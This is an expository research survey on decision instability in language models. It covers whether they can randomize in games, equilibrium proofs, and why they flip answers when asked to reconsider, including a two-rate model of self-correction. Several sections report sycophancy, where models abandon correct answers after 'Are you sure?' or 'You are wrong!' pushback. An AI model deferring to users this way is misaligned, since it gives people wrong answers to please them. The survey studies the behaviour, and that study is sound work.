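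### Can a language model carry out a mixed choice?

Mixed choices are the only stable ones in Death in Damascus and matching pennies. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that even if the players in matching pennies can predict each other accurately, a player who decides to flip a coin has no reason to revise that decision. Language models might seem well suited to making mixed choices because they draw each token at random. They are also easy to predict statistically, since anyone with access to the same model can give it the same problem a hundred times and count the answers.

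Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 independent requests at each probability. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45 per cent of the time, it answered "1" in 2 per cent of cases. Its answers flipped almost completely from "0" to "1" as the requested probability passed 50 per cent, and raising the temperature to the maximum made almost no difference. The seven other models they tested behaved the same way.

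The models often identified the right policy but did not follow it. In one task, a model had to assign a fragment of genetic code to one of two genes, and the sensible policy was to choose gene A 40 per cent of the time. All five models that attempted the task identified this policy, then chose gene B nearly every time. Asking for several answers at once brought the average closer to the target, because later answers compensated for earlier ones, but it also made the answers too regular. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers, each with a 15 per cent chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than would happen by chance.

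In a business game from the same study, Gemini began the kind of reasoning that decision theorists study but did not follow it through. A startup chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to match its choice. The startup earns nothing if the products match. If they differ, the affordable one pays $15 million and the luxury one $10 million. Gemini reasoned that the rival would expect the startup to pursue the $15 million and would block it, so it chose luxury. It did not consider that the rival could foresee this too. Armendt made the same complaint about Egan's treatment of Mary. Against a rival who predicts well, the startup should choose luxury 60 per cent of the time, which earns it $6 million on average whichever product the rival chooses.

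Those were 2025 models. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a matching-pennies game in which one of the matcher's prizes varies. The two players choose Top or Bottom and Left or Right. With prizes in multiples of a base amount and the matcher's listed first, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
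| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The matcher is indifferent between Top and Bottom when k × P(Left) = 1, so in equilibrium the opponent plays Left with probability 1/k. The matcher should play Top half the time at every k, because that keeps the opponent indifferent. Raising the matcher's prize should therefore change only the opponent's choices.

When k was 8 and the models reasoned before answering, they instead played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of human subjects also played Top. A player can respond to the wrong payoffs, so responding to payoffs is weak evidence that a model is making a strategic mixed choice.

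At k = 2 the models' overall shares were close to one half, as the equilibrium requires, but only because Foster listed each option first in half of the prompts and the models nearly always chose whichever came first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the matcher. Someone who saw only the totals could mistake this order effect for a mixed choice or sampling noise.

In a separate task, Foster stated the probabilities and asked the models only to choose according to them. Without a tool, none did so reliably, and showing them their own past choices didn't solve the problem. With a random-number generator, their choices came much closer to the stated probabilities. But in the game, most remained exploitable even with the generator, because they still had to work out which probabilities to use.

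Ordinary code can also maintain the probabilities in place of the model. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) used one language model to represent a group of commuters. The probability it gave each route set the share of the group on that route. This is close to a Newcomblike decision process, because a route becomes slower as the model's policy favours it. When the model rewrote the probabilities each day, the traffic kept fluctuating. The traffic became stable when the model only named routes to use more and a fixed formula adjusted the probabilities, by steps that shrank over time. It also ended up close to equilibrium, which is more informative than the stability because shrinking steps would stabilise any process.

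### A proof that reasoning agents approach equilibrium

These failures seem to conflict with a proof in Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). Kang treats a language model playing a repeated game as an agent that updates its beliefs about the other player's strategy by Bayes's rule, draws one strategy at random from those beliefs, and plays a best response to it.

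An agent that draws one hypothesis and acts on it can earn less than one that weighs them all. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most 1 − Σp², where each p is the probability of one hypothesis. With two hypotheses at 90 and 10 per cent, this bound is 0.18, and it falls to zero as the agent becomes sure of the other player's strategy. Kang proves that if every player behaves like this, then with probability 1 play eventually gets and stays arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

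The proof depends on three main assumptions.

- Each agent chooses among a finite list of hypotheses, and the other player's true strategy is on the list with a probability above zero.
- Experience eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a different response.
- For at least one player, committing to some pure act and letting the others respond to it pays no less than the amount to which the others could hold that player.

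The last assumption excludes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads or tails gets −1, but one who responds well to the other player's strategy gets at least 0. The same feature makes a pure choice unratifiable when a predictor is involved. Kang's theorem therefore applies to different games from the experiments on mixing. The agent's randomness gradually stops mattering in Kang's games, whereas players of matching pennies must keep randomizing indefinitely.

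Kang's experiments have the same limit. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five games, all of which have equilibria in pure choices, for at least 200 rounds. In one condition, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, and a program simulated the possible responses to find the best. In at least 99.5 per cent of late rounds, these agents followed a cooperative pattern described in their prompts. Agents that answered directly, or predicted only the opponent's next move, never followed it. When the agents had to learn the payoffs, the figure for the first method fell to between 73 and 79 per cent. Since a program did the optimising, these results are better evidence for the combined system than for the unaided model.

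Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, give reasons to doubt that unaided models fit Kang's description. They trained simple classifiers to read three open models' estimates of an opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity. In about 95 per cent of repeated two-by-two games, a best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play. The correlation between the models' belief updates and those given by Bayes's rule also declined over the rounds, falling below half its starting value by round 10. However, these models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better.

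### The missing test

There seems to be no published experiment that tests a language model on Death in Damascus. The closest evidence is about how models reason when their own choice indicates what another player will choose. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten answers at each level.

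Six models always defected when the similarity score was 0 per cent and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. In their written reasoning, they often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as an evidential decision theorist would. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to argue that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and never above that. An informal poll on the forum LessWrong, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found that the leading models also agreed on taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

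Neither problem can reveal decision instability, because in each one a causal reasoner has an act that remains best whatever it expects to do. The results do suggest that many models might not face instability in Death in Damascus, since the two cities are tied under evidential reasoning. Sampling noise could still make their answers alternate.

The version of Death in Damascus where the journey reduces the payoff by 2 units would distinguish between these explanations. An evidential reasoner prefers to stay at every level of predictor accuracy, whereas a model with decision instability should start switching as the stated accuracy passes 60 per cent, the point at which staying stops being ratifiable. If the model switches just as often when told that the predictor is guessing, something other than decision instability is causing the switching.

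## Why a language model changes its answer when it reconsiders

If a model keeps changing its answer to an exam question, the cause can't be decision instability in the strict sense, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of what the model will say. Most experiments on changes of mind in language models use questions like this, so they mainly show how often the more ordinary causes occur.

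### Four causes of a flip

A flip is a change of the final answer from one round to the next. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, its user asks it to think again, and it answers C. There are four likely explanations:

- **Sampling noise:** the model's assessment is the same as before, but the random draw came out differently.
- **Correction of an error:** the model worked through the question again and found a mistake.
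- **Deference to a challenge:** the model switched because somebody seemed to disagree with B.
- **Self-undermining evaluation:** the model rated B lower because B was its current answer.

Each explanation has its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Ask the question afresh several times | The answers vary about as much as they do after a request to reconsider |
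| Correction | Use questions with known answers | More answers go from wrong to right than from right to wrong |
| Deference | Delete the challenge and keep everything else | Most of the flips disappear |
| Self-undermining evaluation | Change only which option the record shows as the current answer | An option's rating falls when it is the current answer |

The test for correction works because random variation makes a change from right to wrong as likely as a change from wrong to right. If a model answers correctly with probability p on every independent draw, each of these changes has probability p(1 − p). A clear surplus of either one therefore needs another explanation.

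Self-undermining evaluation is the only one of these causes that resembles an unratifiable choice, because it is the only one in which holding an option makes it look worse. Noise does not change the assessment of B. A correction favours C whichever answer came first, so it gives no reason to switch back. Deference can produce strict alternation if a user asks "Are you sure?" every round and only two answers are plausible, but the alternation stops when the user stops asking.

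### Changes when nobody objects

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often models change their answers without any outside influence. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. The analysis covers the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, for a total of 5,200 first answers. Starting from the same first answer each time, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

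When the agents reflected alone, 37 per cent of the pairs changed. Of these 1,923 changes, 727 went from wrong to right, 452 from right to wrong, and 744 from one wrong answer to another. The agents abandoned about 45 per cent of their wrong answers and 24 per cent of their right ones. This difference suggests that some of the changes were corrections, but it isn't conclusive. The questions were chosen by whether the first answers differed, which can make a new set of answers look better or worse than the first.

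The 37 per cent figure also applies only to questions on which the copies disagreed. If none of the unanimous answers would have changed, the share over all 24,500 first answers would be about 8 per cent.

To find out how much was noise, Hao and colleagues used 198 hard science questions from another benchmark, without selecting for disagreement. Pairs of identical requests produced different answers 22.4 per cent of the time. They then showed the model one of its earlier answers, without the reasoning behind it, and gave it one of two instructions, neither of which said that anything was wrong. When they asked it to answer the question again, it changed 8.8 per cent of its answers. Asking it to "reconsider" the question nearly doubled that rate, to 16.7 per cent.

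Both rates are lower than the 22.4 per cent for fresh attempts. If the model judged an answer less favourably because it already held that answer, showing it its earlier answer should have made a change more likely. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed in other ways, but it is evidence against a built-in tendency towards self-undermining evaluation.

Other models behaved very differently. On the exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers when reflecting alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. Each model faced only the questions on which its own copies had disagreed, 141 for DeepSeek and 337 for Qwen, so the two figures cover different sets of questions. When Qwen3-Plus saw the other agents' answers, it changed only 48 per cent of its own. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing those answers may have steadied an otherwise highly unstable model.

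Seeing other agents' answers did cause GPT-4o to make additional changes. In 29 per cent of the 3,277 pairs where the answer had stayed the same under reflection, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. These switches were 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves between wrong answers. Some may still have been noise, since an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second attempt. Without the reflection condition, however, the influence of other agents would have looked much larger, because 55 per cent of all flips after seeing other agents' answers came from pairs that had also flipped under reflection alone.

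In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and showed it four constructed answers from other agents, varying only how many were correct. The agent ended up right 6 per cent of the time when none of the four was correct, 14 per cent with one, 61 per cent with two and 89 per cent with three. Following a majority can be sensible, but the agents saw no reasons for the answers, so their accuracy depended on how many of the others were right. An instruction to be more independent suppressed good switches along with bad ones and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

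### "Are you sure?"

Users often challenge a model without giving a reason. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models classification tasks, then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models frequently changed their answers, and their accuracy often fell.

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, the researchers tried two separate follow-ups, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

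| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 54 per cent of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71 per cent when told it was wrong. Deference is the natural explanation for such lopsided numbers, since neither noise nor successful correction explains them, but Saadat and Nemzer had no condition in which the model answered again without being challenged. The smaller, more balanced counts, such as Claude's 9 and 10, could easily be noise.

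Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, supply the missing control. (Sycophancy here means giving way to a user regardless of the merits.) They replayed the same conversation with and without one line of pushback, and measured

effect of the line = flip rate with the line − flip rate without it.

They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the replays used 240 short moral stories in which the model had to judge whether an action was wrong or acceptable.

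Models that changed their answers under one kind of pushback often kept them under another. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, rankings under one kind of pushback were almost unrelated to rankings under the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single "deference" score would therefore predict little about how a model responds to a different kind of challenge.

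When a model is nearly tied between two answers, it is more likely to defer to an opposing opinion, as well as to change its answer at random. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers from each model for every story. The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. The opposing opinion didn't move Claude Opus 5, even on stories where its own answers were split.

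On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang could also check whether a flip improved the answer. The model had to follow a small program by hand and say whether a number ended above a threshold. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. By contrast, when a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no working, and it was more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones.

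The test in the table above would count Sonnet's corrections as deference, because most of them disappear when the challenge is removed. But the challenge prompted the model to recalculate, and the calculation changed the answer. To distinguish deference from recalculation, an experimenter has to remove the challenge and also use known answers to check whether the flips went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

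The phrasing of a question can also bias the answer. Huang and Zhang asked some models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of these questions. Under pressure, the answers often shifted towards "no" on both, although "no" has opposite meanings there. The largest shift on the moral stories was 26 points. If a loop uses only the question "Is this plan acceptable?", a change of verdict could therefore partly reflect a bias towards the word "no".

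### Arguments attributed to the model itself

A challenge can also include reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. In a new session, a model answered the same question. If it was right, it received the argument for a wrong option and answered again. The prompt said that the reasoning supported another choice, but not that anybody disagreed.

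All the first answers were correct, but the models abandoned between 17.5 per cent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) of them. Averaged over models, these flips were most common on questions about moral disputes (81 per cent) and least common in elementary mathematics (21 per cent), where an answer is easier to check. The argument's length made little difference on average. When models argued against one another, the identity of the challenged model explained 77 per cent of the variation in flip rates, and the identity of the arguer explained 12 per cent.

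Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, which would have let them work through a problem at length before answering. The rates may therefore be higher than they would be for models that can check an argument first. Most of Huang and Zhang's results have the same limitation, since nine of their eleven models ran without visible reasoning.

In another condition, the prompt also said that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session. This raised every model's flip rate, by 7.1 points on average. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 2.9 for the larger Qwen3.5-35B. Since the arguments were the same, the models seem to have given more weight to reasoning when it was attributed to them.

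That is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for models to rate their own choices lower. It also shows that favoring past output doesn't always make decisions stable. In a loop that keeps its whole history, the model's abandoned drafts are also its own output, so an old argument for plan B could later count against plan A.

### Does holding an answer count against it?

An experiment to isolate self-undermining evaluation would keep the question and the options fixed and vary only the record of the current choice. Half of the runs, chosen at random, would tell the model that it had answered A, and the other half that it had answered B. The model would then rate both options. Let r(A | B) be the rating of A when the record says B. The effect of holding A is

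h(A) = r(A | A) − r(A | B).

A negative h(A) means that A loses value when it is the current choice. The evaluation is then self-undermining if nothing in the question depends on a forecast of the answer. In Death in Damascus with a 90 per cent reliable book, h is −8 for each city, but the drop is justified because the book forecasts the choice.

The ratings also show whether a loop will alternate. Suppose the model always moves to the option with the higher rating. It switches from A to B if r(A | A) < r(B | A), and back again if r(B | B) < r(A | B). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

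h(A) + h(B) < 0.

So if holding an option raises its rating on average, ratings alone can't make the model go back and forth between the two.

As controls, some runs of the experiment should omit the recorded choice, and others should attribute it to somebody else. Repeating each prompt several times would measure the noise. The experimenter should also collect more than one kind of rating. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the confidence a model states mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while the probabilities of its answer tokens follow the evidence more closely. A change in stated confidence alone might therefore be a poor measure of how the model weighs the evidence.

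No published experiment seems to combine all of this, but several come close. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for each city. Before answering a second time, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also saw either advice from a fictitious second model or a blank where the advice would have been.

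Across all the advice conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5 per cent of its first answers when they were hidden from it and 13.1 per cent when they were visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Showing the model its answer also raised its confidence, measured from token probabilities, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of showing the answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to a different model, so Gemma wasn't simply repeating whatever answer was in the context.

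In an easy task, the model usually rejected a recorded answer that was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer in the record with the wrong number. The model rejected the recorded answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when the record showed its real answer.

The same models overreacted to disagreement. When Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes's rule would, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. This combination explains how a model can seem to hold its answer too firmly when left alone but give it up too easily when somebody objects.

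Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, came closer to varying the recorded choice independently of the model's preferences. For every option of each exam question, right or wrong, they recorded that option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Six open models all gave higher ratings to answers recorded as their own. Ratings rose by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the rating method, and the increase appeared in token probabilities as well as stated confidence.

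This comparison covered options the model would not have picked, so the rise can't come only from good answers being recorded as its own. The model might also give less weight to answers suggested by users, which would explain part of the rise. Repeating the comparison without naming an author could rule this out.

Huang and Zhang provide similar evidence from newer commercial models. They planted a verdict in the conversation as if the model had given it, choosing the side the model took less often. With no pushback, the models gave a different verdict only about half as often as they would have if they had answered afresh, and about 40 per cent as often when the planted verdict came with a written rationale. An unusual answer thus became more stable once it appeared in the conversation as the model's own.

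*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes models' related tendency to interpret neutral features in favour of the option they have chosen. All this evidence indicates that, without outside influence, models tend to rate a choice higher because it is their own, so h is usually positive. If a model alternates between two answers during self-criticism, the likely causes are noise, deference, or the instruction it is following.

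### Instructions that always find a fault

The wording of an operator's request can make a model's evaluation self-undermining. If the operator asks "Is there anything wrong with this plan?", the model can answer "no" and keep the plan, which is then a fixed point of the loop. The request "Find the biggest flaw in this plan and propose a better one" assumes that a flaw and a better plan exist. A model that always obeys this request replaces every plan with a different one, so the loop has no fixed point. If there are only two plans, the model must alternate between them.

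An instruction to find a fault can have nearly the same effect, even if it doesn't demand a new plan. The critic examines only the current plan, so the other plan gains an advantage because its flaws go unexamined. Suppose again that plan A is worth 10 points and plan B is worth 8. In each review, the critic finds a new fault in the current plan and permanently deducts 1 point from its score. The agent switches only when the other plan scores higher.

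| Review | Plan under review | Score of A afterwards | Score of B afterwards | Next plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 8 | A |
| 2 | A | 8 | 8 | A |
| 3 | A | 7 | 8 | B |
| 4 | B | 7 | 7 | B |
| 5 | B | 7 | 6 | A |
| 6 | A | 6 | 6 | A |
| 7 | A | 5 | 6 | B |

From then on the agent switches after every second review. When the penalty applied only to the plan currently held, a deduction of 1 point was too small to make the agent abandon plan A. Here the deductions accumulate, so remembering past criticism makes the loop less stable. The loop would settle if the faults became less serious quickly enough. With deductions of 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, plan A would never lose its full lead of 2 points.

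Experiments on code review suggest that models find faults when asked to. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. Some prompts asked only for yes or no, others also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a fix. The models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt asked for more, so even a conditional request for repairs seems to encourage fault-finding.

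*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports the same bias and a partial remedy. The model reported fewer imaginary defects when it first listed what the program has to do and then checked each requirement in turn. With a list, the model can stop looking for defects once the program meets every requirement.

Forced changes also tend to reduce accuracy. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) represents an instruction that pushes for change as one that randomly alters a share γ of the answers the model would otherwise have kept. Suppose a model would have kept all its answers, a share a of them are right, and each question has n options. If the replacements are spread evenly over the other options, accuracy changes by

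γ × [(1 − a)/(n − 1) − a].

Switching answers at random to other options lowers expected accuracy whenever the model does better than guessing. With four options and 75 per cent accuracy, switching a fifth of the answers this way would reduce accuracy to about 62 per cent. In experiments from the same work, neutral requests to check an answer improved the accuracy of all four models, while requests that pushed for a change sometimes lowered it.

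The operator of the database agent can check for this cause without knowing the model's internals by presenting plans A and B side by side, marking neither as current, and asking for the same number of criticisms of each. If the agent then consistently prefers one plan, the way the operator asked for criticism caused the earlier alternation.

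## How overall accuracy can settle while single answers keep changing

When Gemini 2.5 Pro reconsidered its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-level questions, its accuracy rose from 34.2 to 35.4 per cent. The net gain was small because 10.6 per cent of all its answers went from wrong to right while 9.3 per cent went from right to wrong. About one answer in five therefore switched between right and wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The figures cover a single revision, but a simple model shows how answers could keep switching indefinitely while overall accuracy stays steady.

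### The two-rate model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe revision with two rates:

- CL, the "confidence level", is the chance that a right answer is still right after revision.
- CS, the "critique score", is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

If a(t) is the accuracy after round t, the accuracy one round later is

a(t+1) = CL × a(t) + CS × (1 − a(t)).

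So far this is bookkeeping. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, add the assumption that CL and CS are the same in every round, which lets them forecast a whole series of revisions from the first one. Accuracy stops moving at the value a* that the equation leaves unchanged. Setting a(t+1) = a(t) = a* and solving gives

a* = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

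Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation then gives

a(t+1) − a* = (CL − CS) × (a(t) − a*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by CL − CS. The limit itself doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

Suppose CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.2, and the model starts with half its answers right. Accuracy then approaches a limit of 0.2/0.3, or 66.7 per cent, and each round shrinks the gap to that limit to 70 per cent of its previous size. The figures in the table are percentages of all answers.

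| Round | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total crossing | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 62.7 |
| Much later | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 66.7 |

Accuracy gains shrink because each round corrects fewer wrong answers and turns more right answers wrong, until the two effects cancel out. The total number of answers that switch between right and wrong hardly falls. Once accuracy settles, right answers are twice as common as wrong ones and half as likely to switch, so about 13 per cent of all answers still switch in every later round. The total number of changed answers is higher, because this figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

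In this example, the answer to a single question stays right for an average of ten rounds, then wrong for an average of five, and keeps alternating. It never reaches a fixed point, and it isn't in a limit cycle either, because it switches at irregular times. Fictitious play in matching pennies also had a steady average while the moves kept changing, but that average was over rounds, whereas accuracy is an average over questions.

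A level accuracy curve can't show how many answers are still changing. With CL = 0.99 and CS = 0.02, accuracy again settles at 66.7 per cent, but only 1.3 per cent of answers switch between right and wrong in each round.

The limit also explains why revision can hurt a strong model and help a weak one. On school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B improved from 71.0 to 78.1 per cent after one revision, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6 to 92.1. GPT-4 Turbo was better at keeping right answers (CL = 0.968, against 0.917 for Llama) but worse at repairing wrong ones (CS = 0.239, against 0.449). These rates imply a limit of about 88 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, which started above it, and about 84 per cent for Llama, which started below it.

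### How the request moves the rates

In the same work, three ways of asking Llama 3 8B to revise each gave a different pair of rates on those problems. The last two columns are forecasts, calculated by applying the formulas above to the measured rates.

| Request | CL | CS | Long-run accuracy | Answers crossing per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think your answer is likely to be correct", then a request to refine it | 0.935 | 0.329 | 84% | 11% |
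| The question again | 0.917 | 0.449 | 84% | 14% |
| "Are you sure?", then a request to reconsider | 0.777 | 0.479 | 68% | 30% |

Expressing doubt raised CS slightly but lowered CL a lot. The forecast accuracy of 68 per cent is below the model's starting accuracy, and the 2025 theory paper likewise reports that accuracy fell under repeated "Are you sure?" prompts. The two requests with nearly the same long-run accuracy differ in how often answers switch between right and wrong, and comparing only final scores would not show this difference.

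If CL equals CS, the next answer is equally likely to be right whether the current one is right or wrong, so accuracy reaches its limit in one round. If CS is larger than CL, then CL − CS is negative, and accuracy alternates between above and below the limit, getting closer each round.

Yang and colleagues measured a case of this on yes/no questions, where asking Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" gave a CL of 0.546 and a CS of 0.623. The resulting factor is only −0.08, so the alternation would die out almost at once.

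A version of Llama 2 7B trained only on examples of a wrong answer followed by the right one was much more extreme. When there are only two possible answers, a model can fit every such example by reversing whatever answer it sees. This model nearly did that. It kept 1.3 per cent of its right answers (a CL of 0.013) and corrected 98.9 per cent of its wrong ones (a CS of 0.989), so its accuracy fell from 58.8 to 41.5 per cent in one round. If those rates held, accuracy in the next three rounds would be 58.4, 41.9 and 58.0 per cent. Had the model started at 50 per cent, its accuracy would have hardly changed, even though almost every answer would have changed in every round.

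Here training produced something close to a self-undermining evaluation. Adding examples in which the model keeps a right answer largely fixed this. The share of right answers the model kept (CL) rose to 0.837, the share of wrong answers it corrected (CS) was 0.578, and revision raised accuracy from 62.4 to 74.0 per cent.

### How well the assumptions hold

Yang and colleagues compared their one-round forecasts with five actual rounds for eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination. The forecast and actual curves were close. They directly checked whether the two rates stay constant only for Llama 3 8B, and both rates barely moved. If CL stays below 1, some right answers must go wrong in every round, so this is fairly good evidence that Llama 3 8B's answers kept changing as its accuracy levelled off.

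Their loop fed back only the latest answer, so it had no memory of earlier rounds, as a conversation does. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) fitted the same two-rate model to conversations in which they repeated a challenge for up to nine turns. They estimated the rates on 80 per cent of the questions and used them to forecast accuracy on the rest. In four examples they report, the forecast for the last turn was off by 0.1 to 4 percentage points.

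Their long-run figures are less trustworthy. For Gemini 1.5 Flash under "Are you sure?", the fitted model implies that accuracy on mathematics questions eventually falls from 41.4 to 25.8 per cent, but the lowest accuracy in ten turns was 36.4 per cent. Under "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy dropped to 19.1 per cent at one point, below its supposed limit of 21.8 per cent. If the rates are constant and CL is above CS, that should happen only by chance.

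*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) has a similar anomaly. When a correction replaced the answer in every round, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at round two and fell at round three. The two-rate model allows accuracy to move in only one direction when CL is above CS, but the drop was small enough that noise could explain it.

The assumption that all questions are alike is the weakest of the three. Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers and never changes a right one. In each round it has a 40 per cent chance of correcting each wrong answer in one group of 50, and it never corrects the other 50. It corrects 20 answers in the first round, so CS looks like 0.2. It then corrects 12 of the remaining 80 (0.15) in the second round and about 7 of 68 (0.11) in the third. A forecast based on the first round would put final accuracy at 100 per cent, but the true limit is 50 per cent, and no answer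 changes once accuracy reaches that level.

Steady accuracy can therefore mean that answers keep switching between right and wrong at equal rates in both directions, or that none are switching, and only a record of individual answers can distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B ended at the same accuracy whether 0, 100 or some intermediate percentage of its starting answers were right. This result doesn't show whether questions differ in how likely their answers are to switch, because a set of questions that did differ would also end at the same accuracy unless some answers never changed.

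Some errors do seem easier for models to correct than others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classifies 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22 per cent of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had fewer errors left that another review could fix, and its correction rate levelled off at 20 per cent after one round. GPT-3.5's rate was still improving in the third round, when it reached 68 per cent.

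### What a checklist adds

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems, covering essays, law and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria, and a response passed only if another model, GPT-4.1, judged that it met all of them. The 34 models tested had up to five turns and could stop earlier if they found nothing left to improve.

Revising without help barely raised scores. Over the five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent and GPT-5 from 27.5 to 29.1 per cent. When Gemini could see the checklist, but was not told which items it had missed, it reached 70.7 per cent on the second turn and 75.8 per cent on the fifth. Llama 3.1 70B stayed below 5 per cent without the checklist and reached 48.2 per cent with it.

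Even if Gemini had kept every passing response, rising from 29.5 to 70.7 per cent would require it to fix at least 58 per cent of its failing ones (a CS of at least 0.58). The unaided result is harder to interpret, because a gain near zero can mean either that the model changes few responses or that repairs and losses cancel out.

Lee and colleagues also published the transitions between correct and incorrect answers for one model, DeepSeek-R1. In the first revision it kept 94 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 3 per cent of its incorrect ones. In the second it kept only 57 per cent and corrected 14 per cent, and after that it again kept nearly all its correct answers. The rates from the first revision would have predicted 43 per cent accuracy after the second, but accuracy was 33 per cent. The two-rate model fails here, perhaps because DeepSeek-R1 had changed how it worked. It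 wrote 70 per cent less reasoning on the second turn than on the first.

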